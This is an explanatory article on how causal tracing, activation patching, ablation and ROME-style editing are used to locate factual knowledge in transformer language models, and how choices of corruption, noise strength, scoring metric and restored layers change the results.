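# How reliable are experiments that locate factual knowledge inside language models?

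## How experiments try to find where a fact is stored

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. The model learned this fact in training, which adjusted its weights until its predictions matched a huge body of text. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The fact is stored somewhere in them, but they aren't labelled, so researchers need experiments to find where.

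The best-known attempt is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. On their project page, they explain that tracing how a model handles facts is one way to understand an otherwise obscure network, and that it might let developers fix a particular wrong, biased or private fact.

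Researchers in this area represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. This is a rather narrow definition of a fact, and it runs in only one direction, from subject to object. The prompt "The famous tower in Paris is the" has a different subject, and a model may well process it differently.

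### The parts of a transformer

All the models concerned are transformers. A transformer first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Needle" may come out as "Need" and "le"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ stands for the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

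$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another, and in these models it works backwards only: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

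Researchers call any of these intermediate vectors an activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the prompt. Much of the trouble with the word "stored" comes from using it for both without saying which one is meant.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the computation at "Tower" cannot depend on the words "is in", which come later. The model may retrieve several facts about the Eiffel Tower at that token, including its city, and select the city after processing "is in". Or it may only pass the name along and retrieve the city at the end of the prompt. We can't tell which from the prompt and the answer alone.

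### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores one activation at a time to its value from the uncorrupted run to see which restorations recover the original answer. It is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

One such experiment compares three runs of a model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". In the clean run, the experimenter records the probability of "Paris" and saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, leaving "is in" unchanged. This makes the subject unrecognisable, and the probability of "Paris" drops. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with its saved clean value, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual.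 If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that activation held enough information about the Eiffel Tower to restore the answer while the rest of the subject was still corrupted.

The tracing effect is the size of the recovery. For an activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noised subject},\ \text{clean } v_{t,\ell}) - p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noised subject})$$

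with the relation unchanged throughout. This raw version has a drawback. A fact to which the model gives only a modest probability in the first place has little to lose and therefore little to recover, so raw effects are hard to compare between facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide by the total damage:

$$\text{scaled effect}(t,\ell) = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noised subject},\ \text{clean } v_{t,\ell}) - p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noised subject})}{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{clean subject}) - p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noised subject})}$$

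Here 0 means that the repair did nothing and 1 that it brought back the whole of the original probability. In one of their examples, about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. A repair that raised it to 0.4 would have a raw effect of 0.399 and a scaled effect of about 0.43. (Nothing forces the values to stay between 0 and 1. A repair can also push the right answer further down, which gives a negative effect.)

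Repeating the restored run for every layer and every token fills in a grid, usually drawn as a heatmap. A five-token prompt in a 48-layer model gives 240 cells. Some of the results are predictable in advance. Restoring the final token at the last layer must recover the answer completely, because the model computes its output from that vector. Restoring "is" or "in" in the lowest layers must do almost nothing, because the noise has barely reached those positions yet. The experimenter hopes to learn from the cells in between. The one with the largest effect is called the tracing peak, and people usually mean this cell when they say that tracing has located a fact.

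What a restoration experiment shows depends on which activation the experimenter restores. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that the earlier layers added to it, so a large effect there shows that information about the subject had arrived by layer 15, but not that layer 15 supplied it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to these methods, noting that a restored component has already received clean versions of everything before it. To find out which components supply the information, experimenters have to restore the MLP outputs or the attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output often has too small an effect to detect, so they restore several adjacent layers together. The number of layers is called the tracing window.

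### What the 2022 study found

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes with the correct object. Without noise, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%. They then added noise set to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, repeating each trace with ten draws of noise, and the average fell to 8.47%. They report the total drop as 18.6 percentage points. The last column below compares each average effect with that drop.

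| Activations restored | Position and layer | Average effect (points) | Share of total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

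The strong effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the prediction has to come together there. The new finding was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject and a third of the way up the network. Restoring one vector there recovered nearly half of what the noise had destroyed, and at that token the MLP layers had about four times the effect of attention. The MLP figure, however, comes from restoring a window of ten of the 48 layers. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP layer at a time, the effects were generally negligible. They concluded that the decisive information builds up across layers, so even by their account tracing located a region rather than a single layer.

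Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers contribute at the early site or are merely on the path. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token as before, but froze the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state so that the repair could not pass through them. Repairs in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while repairs higher up kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change from low to high layers. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn a clean representation of the subject into something the rest of the network needs for the answer, and that this has already happened by the upper layers.

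Averages across prompts hide differences between facts. Restoring the best ten-layer MLP window for each prompt raises the average probability of the correct answer to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Restoring the single window that works best across all prompts raises it to only 15.0%. Some of that gap comes from taking a maximum over noisy measurements, but some reflects real differences between facts. The decisive token in "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", the first word of the name, while "Electric" hardly mattered in "Mitsubishi Electric".

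Meng and colleagues also found that the pattern held when they corrupted one extra token after the subject and when they drew the noise from differently shaped distributions, though the effects shrank. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion weights, had a similar early site, but attention in the first layers played a larger part. Much weaker noise did too little damage to measure, and later work found that the choice of noise strength matters more than these checks suggest.

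### From the tracing peak to an edit

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorized properties of it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

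*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tests the hypothesis with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. The researchers reasoned that if the answer depends on what the middle MLP layers produce at the last subject token, the weights that produce it are the place to write a new answer. ROME treats the layer's second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ represents the subject. It is the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token, averaged over several short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower". The value $v_*$ is the output that would make the model answer "Rome". An optimisation procedure searches for it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a". ROME then replaces $W$ with $W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary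 Wikipedia text produces and $\Lambda$ is a vector scaled so that the new matrix sends $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The added term is a single column multiplied by a single row (hence "rank-one"), and it changes the layer's output strongly for inputs resembling the subject's key and little for most others. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited layer 18 because tracing had put the centre of the MLP effect there.

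"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing edits. Each record contains a true fact and a false object to replace the true one. For example, one record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt, whose answers should change with the edit, and a set of neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the true object, whose answers should stay the same. After the Gazi University edit, the model should still place the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara. Other prompts are used to generate free text about the subject. The model gives the false objects low probabilities before the edit, which makes the test harder than older ones, where the new answer was often already plausible to the model. Hase and colleagues later used the same 652 CounterFact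 facts for both tracing and editing.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one in nearly every case on the edited prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. On the neighbourhood prompts, the true object remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new sentence changed the target just as reliably but lowered the neighbourhood figure to 40.4%. When attention weights at the late site were edited instead, the model repeated the new sentence but returned to the old fact when the wording changed. This is consistent with the idea that late attention transports an answer produced elsewhere.

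When Meng and colleagues swept ROME across layers and tokens, edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18. They took the agreement with their causal tracing results as confirmation that tracing had found the right place. But the agreement was between averages, and when Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, they found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work. Later experiments did not always use tracing to choose the layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), a test of editing methods on moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at the layer preset in the EasyEdit software library.

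### Ablation, the reverse experiment

Ablation removes part of the computation from a normal run, whereas causal tracing repairs a corrupted one. For example, an experimenter might run the intact Eiffel Tower prompt, overwrite the output of a middle MLP layer at "Tower", and measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls.

Researchers can overwrite the activation with zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda favour using another prompt. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, so the damage it does is hard to interpret. The Colosseum prompt has the same grammar as the original and also has a city as its answer, so swapping in its activations disturbs mainly what differs between the two landmarks. This swap also tends to keep the network closer to states it reaches in normal use.

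Tracing restores an activation to test whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while ablation removes one to test whether it is necessary for keeping the answer. Ablation therefore doesn't simply confirm tracing, though people often report the two together as if it did. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy network. If the answer needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but removing either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring either one brings the answer back, but removing just one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, the first where a later component depends on an earlier one, and the second where components duplicate each other's work.

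*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a preprint, proves for a simplified one-block model that patching and ablation measure separate quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. Its clearest example is redundancy. When several components each carry enough to flip the output, patching in any one of them flips it, but ablating any one leaves it unchanged. A layer can therefore pass one test and fail the other even when both experiments are sound.

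### Three things "stored here" can mean

Saying that a fact is stored in layer 18 can be any of three claims. A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes distinguishing them as representational, causal and editable localization. The distinction is useful because each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

The representational claim is that the information can be read out at a particular place in the model. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier on the activations at "Tower" in layer 18 and find that it predicts the right city for landmarks that weren't in its training data. Those activations then contain the city, but the model may not use it there. The same classifier might do as well at layer 25, because the residual stream carries information to later layers.

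The causal claim is that the model's answer depends on activity at this location. Tracing and ablation both test this. As the toy network shows, "depends" can mean that restoring the activity is enough to recover the answer or that removing it makes the answer worse, so experimenters should say which they mean. The claim also applies only to the particular way the prompt was damaged.

A claim that a fact is editable at a given location means that changing the weights there changes the fact, on paraphrases as well as on the original prompt, without altering neighbouring facts. One successful edit shows that a new fact can be written there. Showing that the old fact was stored there, or that this location is better than others, requires at least applying the same editing method at other locations with the same criteria for success.

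In these terms, Meng and colleagues had causal evidence from tracing and evidence of editability from ROME, and they linked the two with a hypothesis about what middle MLP layers do. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the link is still an inference. Activity in layer 18 depends on the weights of every layer below it as well as its own, so even if an activation there is decisive, that layer's weights may not be the only ones, or the best ones, to change. The survey reports no study that has rigorously measured all three properties together. Most direct comparisons so far are between tracing and editing.

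## Changing how the prompt is corrupted

Causal tracing measures how much of a lost answer comes back, so its results depend on how the experimenter made the model lose the answer. A good corruption removes the information about the fact and leaves the rest of the computation running normally. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it should hide which landmark the sentence is about, but the network should still process the words as an English sentence that asks for a place. If the corruption removes too little, the model keeps its answer and there is nothing to restore. If it also disrupts computation unrelated to the tower, restoring an activation may help only by repairing that computation, and the experimenter will mistake the site of the repair for the location of the fact.

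### How much noise to add

Meng and colleagues set the noise to three standard deviations of each model's embeddings, so its strength scales with the size of the embeddings. They chose three because it made the noise strong enough to open a wide gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and didn't derive it from any theory.

This noise has nine times the variance of the original signal in each coordinate of the embedding, but it does not strictly erase the subject. An embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, and the noise is independent in each, so much of it cancels over the whole vector. By a rough calculation that treats embeddings as randomly scattered, a program that searched the vocabulary for the embedding nearest to the noised one would usually still find the right token. The network never learned to run such a search, so the noise makes the subject unreadable to it. The information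 that remains may be one reason why the correct answer kept some of its probability in the 2022 study, though a model can also guess some answers from the relation alone.

Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings was too weak for tracing. They also tried noise spread evenly between minus three and plus three of those standard deviations. The shape of that noise may have little to do with its smaller effects, because its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings. Another variant copied the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Its overall variance is about the same as that of the noise that proved too weak, yet it did enough damage, so the multiple alone doesn't determine how much damage noise does. This variant may do more damage because it acts along the directions in which real embeddings differ.

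Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still produce the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the 2022 study. They credit this observation to Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), but that paper compares kinds of corruption, not strengths of noise, so the warning isn't backed by measurements.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers scored answers by the logit difference, the correct answer's score before the softmax minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Using noise of three standard deviations, they singled out one expert in one layer.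 They then repeated the restoration with that same expert on 128 facts at four noise levels. The fourth column is the ratio of the averages in the two columns before it.

| Noise, in standard deviations | Average drop in logit difference | Average recovery from restoring the expert | Recovery as a share of the drop | Facts with a positive recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% | 43% |
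| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% | 55% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% | 66% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% | 67% |

The damage nearly quadruples between one and two standard deviations of noise and then levels off. The raw recovery changes with it, staying at about 8% of the damage. This is good evidence that dividing by the damage makes average results from different noise levels comparable. It doesn't make weak noise reliable, because at one standard deviation fewer than half of the facts showed any positive recovery. It also doesn't show that the location is stable, since Lu and colleagues didn't search for the best layer and expert again at each noise level.

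Very strong noise is a problem because, once the answer is gone, more noise adds little to the drop but moves the subject further from anything the network processed in training.

### Why one draw of noise is not enough

Different draws of noise corrupt the same prompt to different degrees. One draw may leave the subject partly readable while another makes it unreadable, which changes the gap between the clean and corrupted runs and the recovery at every cell of the grid. The experimenter has to use the same draw in the corrupted and restored runs, or the difference between them will partly reflect the change in noise. Even then, the result depends partly on the draw. Averaging over several draws shrinks this random error with the square root of their number, so the ten draws that Meng and colleagues used for each prompt cut it to about a third.

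Ten draws are still common. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models weigh claims from different sources, averages over ten draws at three standard deviations across all 64 layers of a model. Lu and colleagues used a single draw per fact and list this as a limitation. One draw per fact is tolerable for a claim about the average over 128 facts, because the errors of different facts partly cancel, but it is much weaker evidence for where one particular fact is located.

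### Gaussian noise against a different subject

The main alternative to noise is token replacement, in which the corrupted run uses a prompt with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum prompt from the ablation example. The model processes such a prompt normally but gives a different answer.

To compare the two methods, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts from the data of the 2022 study. The prompts in a pair, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", have different answers but the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues traced, so the pairs lean towards facts that the model recalls well.

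Zhang and Nanda corrupted every prompt both ways, using the usual three standard deviations for the noise. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token and moved this window up through the network. Under noise, the effect rose to a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found theirs. Under token replacement the peak all but vanished. Other window sizes gave the same contrast, with peaks two to five times as high under noise. So did GPT-2 large, which has about half as many weights. (Both corruptions gave large effects in the lowest three layers, but the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences its output on any task, so Zhang and Nanda set these aside.)

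The contrast appeared whether they scored the answer by its probability or by the logit difference. Since they divide logit differences by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, the contrast can't arise simply because noise disrupts the model more. This matters for the original claim about factual recall because Meng and colleagues inferred the role of the middle MLP layers partly from the height of such a peak, and most of that height depends on the choice of corruption.

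In arithmetic, the order can reverse, with token replacement giving sharper peaks than noise, so researchers can't correct for noise by always discounting its peaks. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete, and kept only the problems that the model got right. They corrupted the two numbers in the last problem, either with noise or by replacing them with other random numbers, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the final token. Token replacement gave sharper peaks for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda concluded that tracing can be sensitive to the corruption "in a rather unpredictable way", and nobody has a rule that predicts which method will give the higher peak on a new task.

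### Does noise push the model outside its normal range?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike any it saw in training, and that this stops parts of it from working normally. Their best evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model in which earlier researchers had worked out what many of the attention heads do. (Each layer has several attention heads, and each head draws on its own selection of tokens.) Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Several heads acting at the last token, which Zhang and Nanda call name movers, attend to an earlier name and copy it into the answer.

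On 500 normal prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. To corrupt the prompt by replacement, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary". This made "John" the correct answer, and the heads behaved as usual with the two names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The noise removed the information about which name was repeated, as intended, but it also disturbed how the heads choose between names.

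A restoration experiment supported the same conclusion. Another group of heads normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Under token replacement, restoring the clean signals from these steering heads recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). Under noise, the same restoration recovered only 0.49. The name movers' attention pattern returned nearly to normal under token replacement but stayed disturbed under noise. Zhang and Nanda guess that the noise sends further corrupted information to the name movers through routes that the restoration doesn't block.

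Earlier work reported that a head in the first layer detects repeated names and helps with the task. With noise as the corruption and the answer's probability as the score, that head seemed to make the model worse. It reads the noised embedding directly, and the noise largely removes its usual attention pattern. Token replacement never made the head look harmful. On another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacement picked out a short list of heads that mostly matched earlier, more elaborate analyses, while noise produced a scattered list that had little in common with the replacement list.

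None of this shows that noise misleads experiments on facts. Zhang and Nanda examined the internal behaviour of attention heads in a small model on a task about names, and they call their evidence tentative. They didn't make the same check on the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They also say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. They recommend using token replacement whenever possible, and falling back on noise when no similar subject exists or the tokens don't line up.

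Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the practical guide with Heimersheim, which gives the same advice, so the two shouldn't count as independent endorsements. But the measurements on the name movers don't depend on that advice, and they clearly show that at least some noised runs are abnormal in ways the experimenter didn't intend.

### What a replacement subject leaves in place

Token replacement has the opposite weakness. The Colosseum prompt keeps most of what the two landmarks share, such as being famous buildings in European capitals, so restoring an activation can't reveal where the network handles those shared properties. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that treat the two people differently, but misses any that recognise political leaders in general or make the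 answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

The choice of replacement subject determines what the experiment measures. If the Eiffel Tower is replaced with a basilica in Lyon, the corrupted run still contains the information that points to France, so the restored activations only have to supply what distinguishes Paris from Lyon. If it is replaced with Kinkakuji Temple in Japan, they also have to supply the country and the continent. Both experiments are legitimate, but they could well produce different peaks for the same fact.

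Zhang and Nanda found a case of this in their work on names. When they corrupted the second "John", nearly every variant of the method missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most variants found all three name movers but none of the steering heads. According to the earlier analysis, both sets of heads help the model solve the task, but each corruption exposed only one set.

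This gives a possible explanation for the missing peak in GPT-2 XL. Noise makes the subject unrecognisable, so restoring the middle MLP outputs might help by re-establishing that the subject is a landmark, as well as by supplying information specific to the Eiffel Tower. Under replacement the subject is already a landmark, and the restored layers contribute only the specific information. On this reading, the smaller peak is the better estimate of where the model stores the city. But replacement also introduces a competing answer. The layers outside the window still process the Colosseum and push the output towards "Rome", and the restored layers have to outweigh them. The peak could therefore be small even if the city does come from the restored layers. Zhang and Nanda's experiments don't separate these explanations.

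A peak found by adding noise supports the fairly loose claim that restoring activity at that location is enough for the model to recover from an unreadable subject. Showing where the model distinguishes Paris from Rome requires replacing the subject with another one, preferably several different ones in turn.

### How recent studies deal with the size of the gap

Some researchers still use noise despite the advice to prefer replacement. In 2026, *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Lu and colleagues, and Park and Jo (in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*) all used noise at three standard deviations. Noise works on any prompt, with no need to find a second prompt of equal length. These studies handle the gap between the clean and corrupted runs more carefully, since it varies widely between facts and between models.

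Park and Jo compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, with attention running in both directions. Because the models differ in how confident they are, Park and Jo divided each fact's recovery by the gap between its clean and noised probabilities, as Hase and colleagues had done in 2023. Small gaps can inflate the result, and a few such facts can dominate an average. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 6% on the clean prompt and 5% on the noised one, a restoration that lifts it to 8% has a scaled effect of 300%, although the probability rose by only three points.

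To handle unstable ratios, *Trust, but Don't Verify* keeps every case but raises values below the 5th percentile to that percentile and lowers values above the 95th to that one. Park and Jo instead keep only facts that a model answered correctly, and for their closest comparison between models they also drop facts with a clean probability below 0.1.

Park and Jo then tested whether the location depends on confidence. They split each model's facts into thirds by clean probability and found the peak in the same place in every third, in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, but its height varied. In LLaMA-3-8B, an ordinary model, the scaled peak was 72.6% for the least confident third and 85.9% for the most confident. In its diffusion counterpart, LLaDA-8B, it was 17.7% and 31.0%. The middle third had the lowest peak in three of the four models, so the height did not rise steadily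 with confidence, but it depended considerably on which facts were in the sample.

Park and Jo started from the same 1,209 facts for every model, but by their counts 835 facts entered the close comparison for LLaMA and 548 for LLaDA. About a third of LLaMA's facts had a clean probability of at least 0.9, compared with a tenth of LLaDA's. Comparing the two averages directly would therefore have mixed differences between the models with differences between the facts.

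To avoid this, they compared only facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still lower in every group, at 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and they concluded that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That explanation is plausible, but the matching equalises only the clean probability and not the damage, so a fact that falls from 0.6 to 0.55 is grouped with one that falls to almost zero. Scaling also doesn't establish whether the noise disrupted the two kinds of model in the same way. If noise disrupts more of the other computation in a diffusion model, restoring a single window will recover less of the answer, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

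Lu and colleagues filtered on the damage itself. They accepted a fact only if the correct answer led the wrong one by at least 1.0 in the clean run and the noise cut that lead by at least 0.5. They also required both answers to be single tokens. To collect 256 facts they had to go through 390 CounterFact records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B, an acceptance rate of 65.6% and 44.1%. (They don't report how many records each rule removed.)

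Filters like these make the measurements more stable, but they restrict the average to facts that the model holds confidently and that noise reliably destroys. The excluded facts are not a random sample. A model may keep its answer under noise because it guessed from the relation alone, because it can recognise the subject from little evidence, or because that draw of noise happened to be mild. Mild draws matter more for Lu and colleagues, who used the same single draw to admit a fact and then to trace it, so their sample favours damaging draws as well as suitable facts. The retained facts also differ between models. For example, questions about a person's native language made up 16 of the 256 facts for Qwen3 and 26 for Mixtral. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the two models as separate case studies rather than as a controlled comparison.

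### Tracing single experts

Lu and colleagues used the filtered facts to test whether a layer that restores an answer does so through one expert or several. Qwen3 has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, while Mixtral has eight and uses two. The researchers chose a layer and an expert using half of the facts, then tested the choice on the other half. They did all restorations at the final token of the prompt, so the results concern the late stage of recall and not the last subject token.

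In Qwen3, restoring the whole output of the chosen layer, 44, raised the logit difference on the test facts by 0.90, about a sixth of the average damage. Restoring expert 69 alone recovered 0.46, roughly half of the layer's effect and 0.40 more than other experts active in the same layer. Inserting the expert's clean contribution from a different fact recovered nothing, so its contribution was specific to the fact. But restoring the expert never made the correct answer the model's top choice.

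The result for Mixtral was different. Layer 19 did best on the facts used to choose a layer, but layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts, so Lu and colleagues describe a broad band of layers rather than a single location. The expert they selected in layer 19 recovered 0.18 less than the other active expert. The two active experts together reproduced the layer's effect and did better on average than other pairs from the same layer. A layer-level trace would have looked successful in both models, but part of the effect belonged to a particular expert only in Qwen3.

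They repeated the analysis with both thresholds halved and 512 facts per model. The new test set shared only 15 of its 256 facts with the old one. Expert 69 in Qwen3 still had an advantage of 0.36 over its neighbours. The Mixtral expert's disadvantage shrank to 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. Under the looser filter, the claim that it does worse than its partner is therefore less secure than the claim that it does no better.

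## Changing the score and the number of layers restored

After choosing how to corrupt the prompt, the experimenter must also decide how to measure the recovery of the answer and how many layers to restore at once. Each choice can move the tracing peak or change its height, even though the model stays the same.

### Three scores for the same answer

When token replacement swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the right answer $r$ is "Paris" and the rival answer $r'$ is "Rome". Zhang and Nanda compared three ways to score how much a restoration brings back "Paris".

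The simplest is the raw tracing effect of the 2022 study, the gain $P_{\text{restored}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$ in the right answer's probability.

The logit difference (LD) uses the scores before the softmax, or logits:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r'), \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

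The softmax divides every word's exponentiated logit by the same total, so LD also equals the natural logarithm of $P(r)/P(r')$. When LD is zero, the two answers are equally likely.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output of a run with that of the clean run, summing over every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_w P_{\text{clean}}(w) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(w)}{P(w)}, \qquad \text{effect} = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

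The divergence is zero only if the two outputs are identical, so a restoration scores well if it brings the whole output closer to the clean one.

Each score misses some effects. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all city names by the same amount. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, because in the John and Mary task a head that raises all names equally doesn't help to choose between them. For factual questions it is also a disadvantage, because working out that the answer must be a city is part of answering the question. The logit difference also ignores all other answers, so a restoration can score well by raising "Paris" above "Rome" even if the model still ranks a third word higher. Gaussian noising doesn't supply a second answer to compare with the correct one, so Zhang and Nanda took one from the paired prompt.

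KL divergence doesn't require a wrong answer to compare with the right one, but it counts any return towards the clean output, including changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the fact. The probability of the right answer measures that answer specifically, but it can't fall below zero, and equal changes in the logits can change it by very different amounts.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "Paris" and "Rome", so that $P(\text{Paris}) = 1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$, where LD is the logit difference (Paris minus Rome). Suppose also that LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and that two sites, A and B, each add 2 to it when restored.

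| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | KL divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Corrupted | −4 | 0.018 | 3.86 |
| A or B restored | −2 | 0.119 | 2.00 |
| A and B restored | 0 | 0.500 | 0.60 |

In logit difference, restoring A or B alone gains 2 and restoring both gains 4, so the effects add up exactly. In probability, the single gains of 0.10 sum to 0.20, but restoring both gains 0.48. In KL divergence, the single gains of 1.86 sum to 3.71, slightly more than the joint gain of 3.25. A and B work together in the same way in every column. The extra 0.28 in probability comes entirely from the shape of the softmax, which is nearly flat when an answer is very unlikely and steepest when its probability is around one half.

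The same flatness makes harmful components hard to detect. If restoring a third site lowered the logit difference by 2, from −4 to −6, the probability would drop from 0.018 to 0.002. That drop of 0.016 is about a sixth of the gain from restoring a site that raises the logit difference by 2.

### Components that lower the right answer

GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the model less likely to choose the correct name in the John and Mary task. Earlier researchers had identified both, so Zhang and Nanda could check which scores detect them. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across all heads.

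Under token replacement, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoration could lower it by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, so a harmful head was detected only if it removed nearly all of the remaining probability. One of the two harmful heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and was missed, while the logit difference and KL divergence detected both. Under noise, the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, which could fall much further, and all three scores detected both heads.

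Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, which cut the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Probability now missed both harmful heads, but the logit difference still found them. KL divergence isn't a safe substitute, since it missed both heads when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John". For factual recall, a probability heatmap made with a strong corruption can therefore show which sites help but will rarely show sites that suppress the answer.

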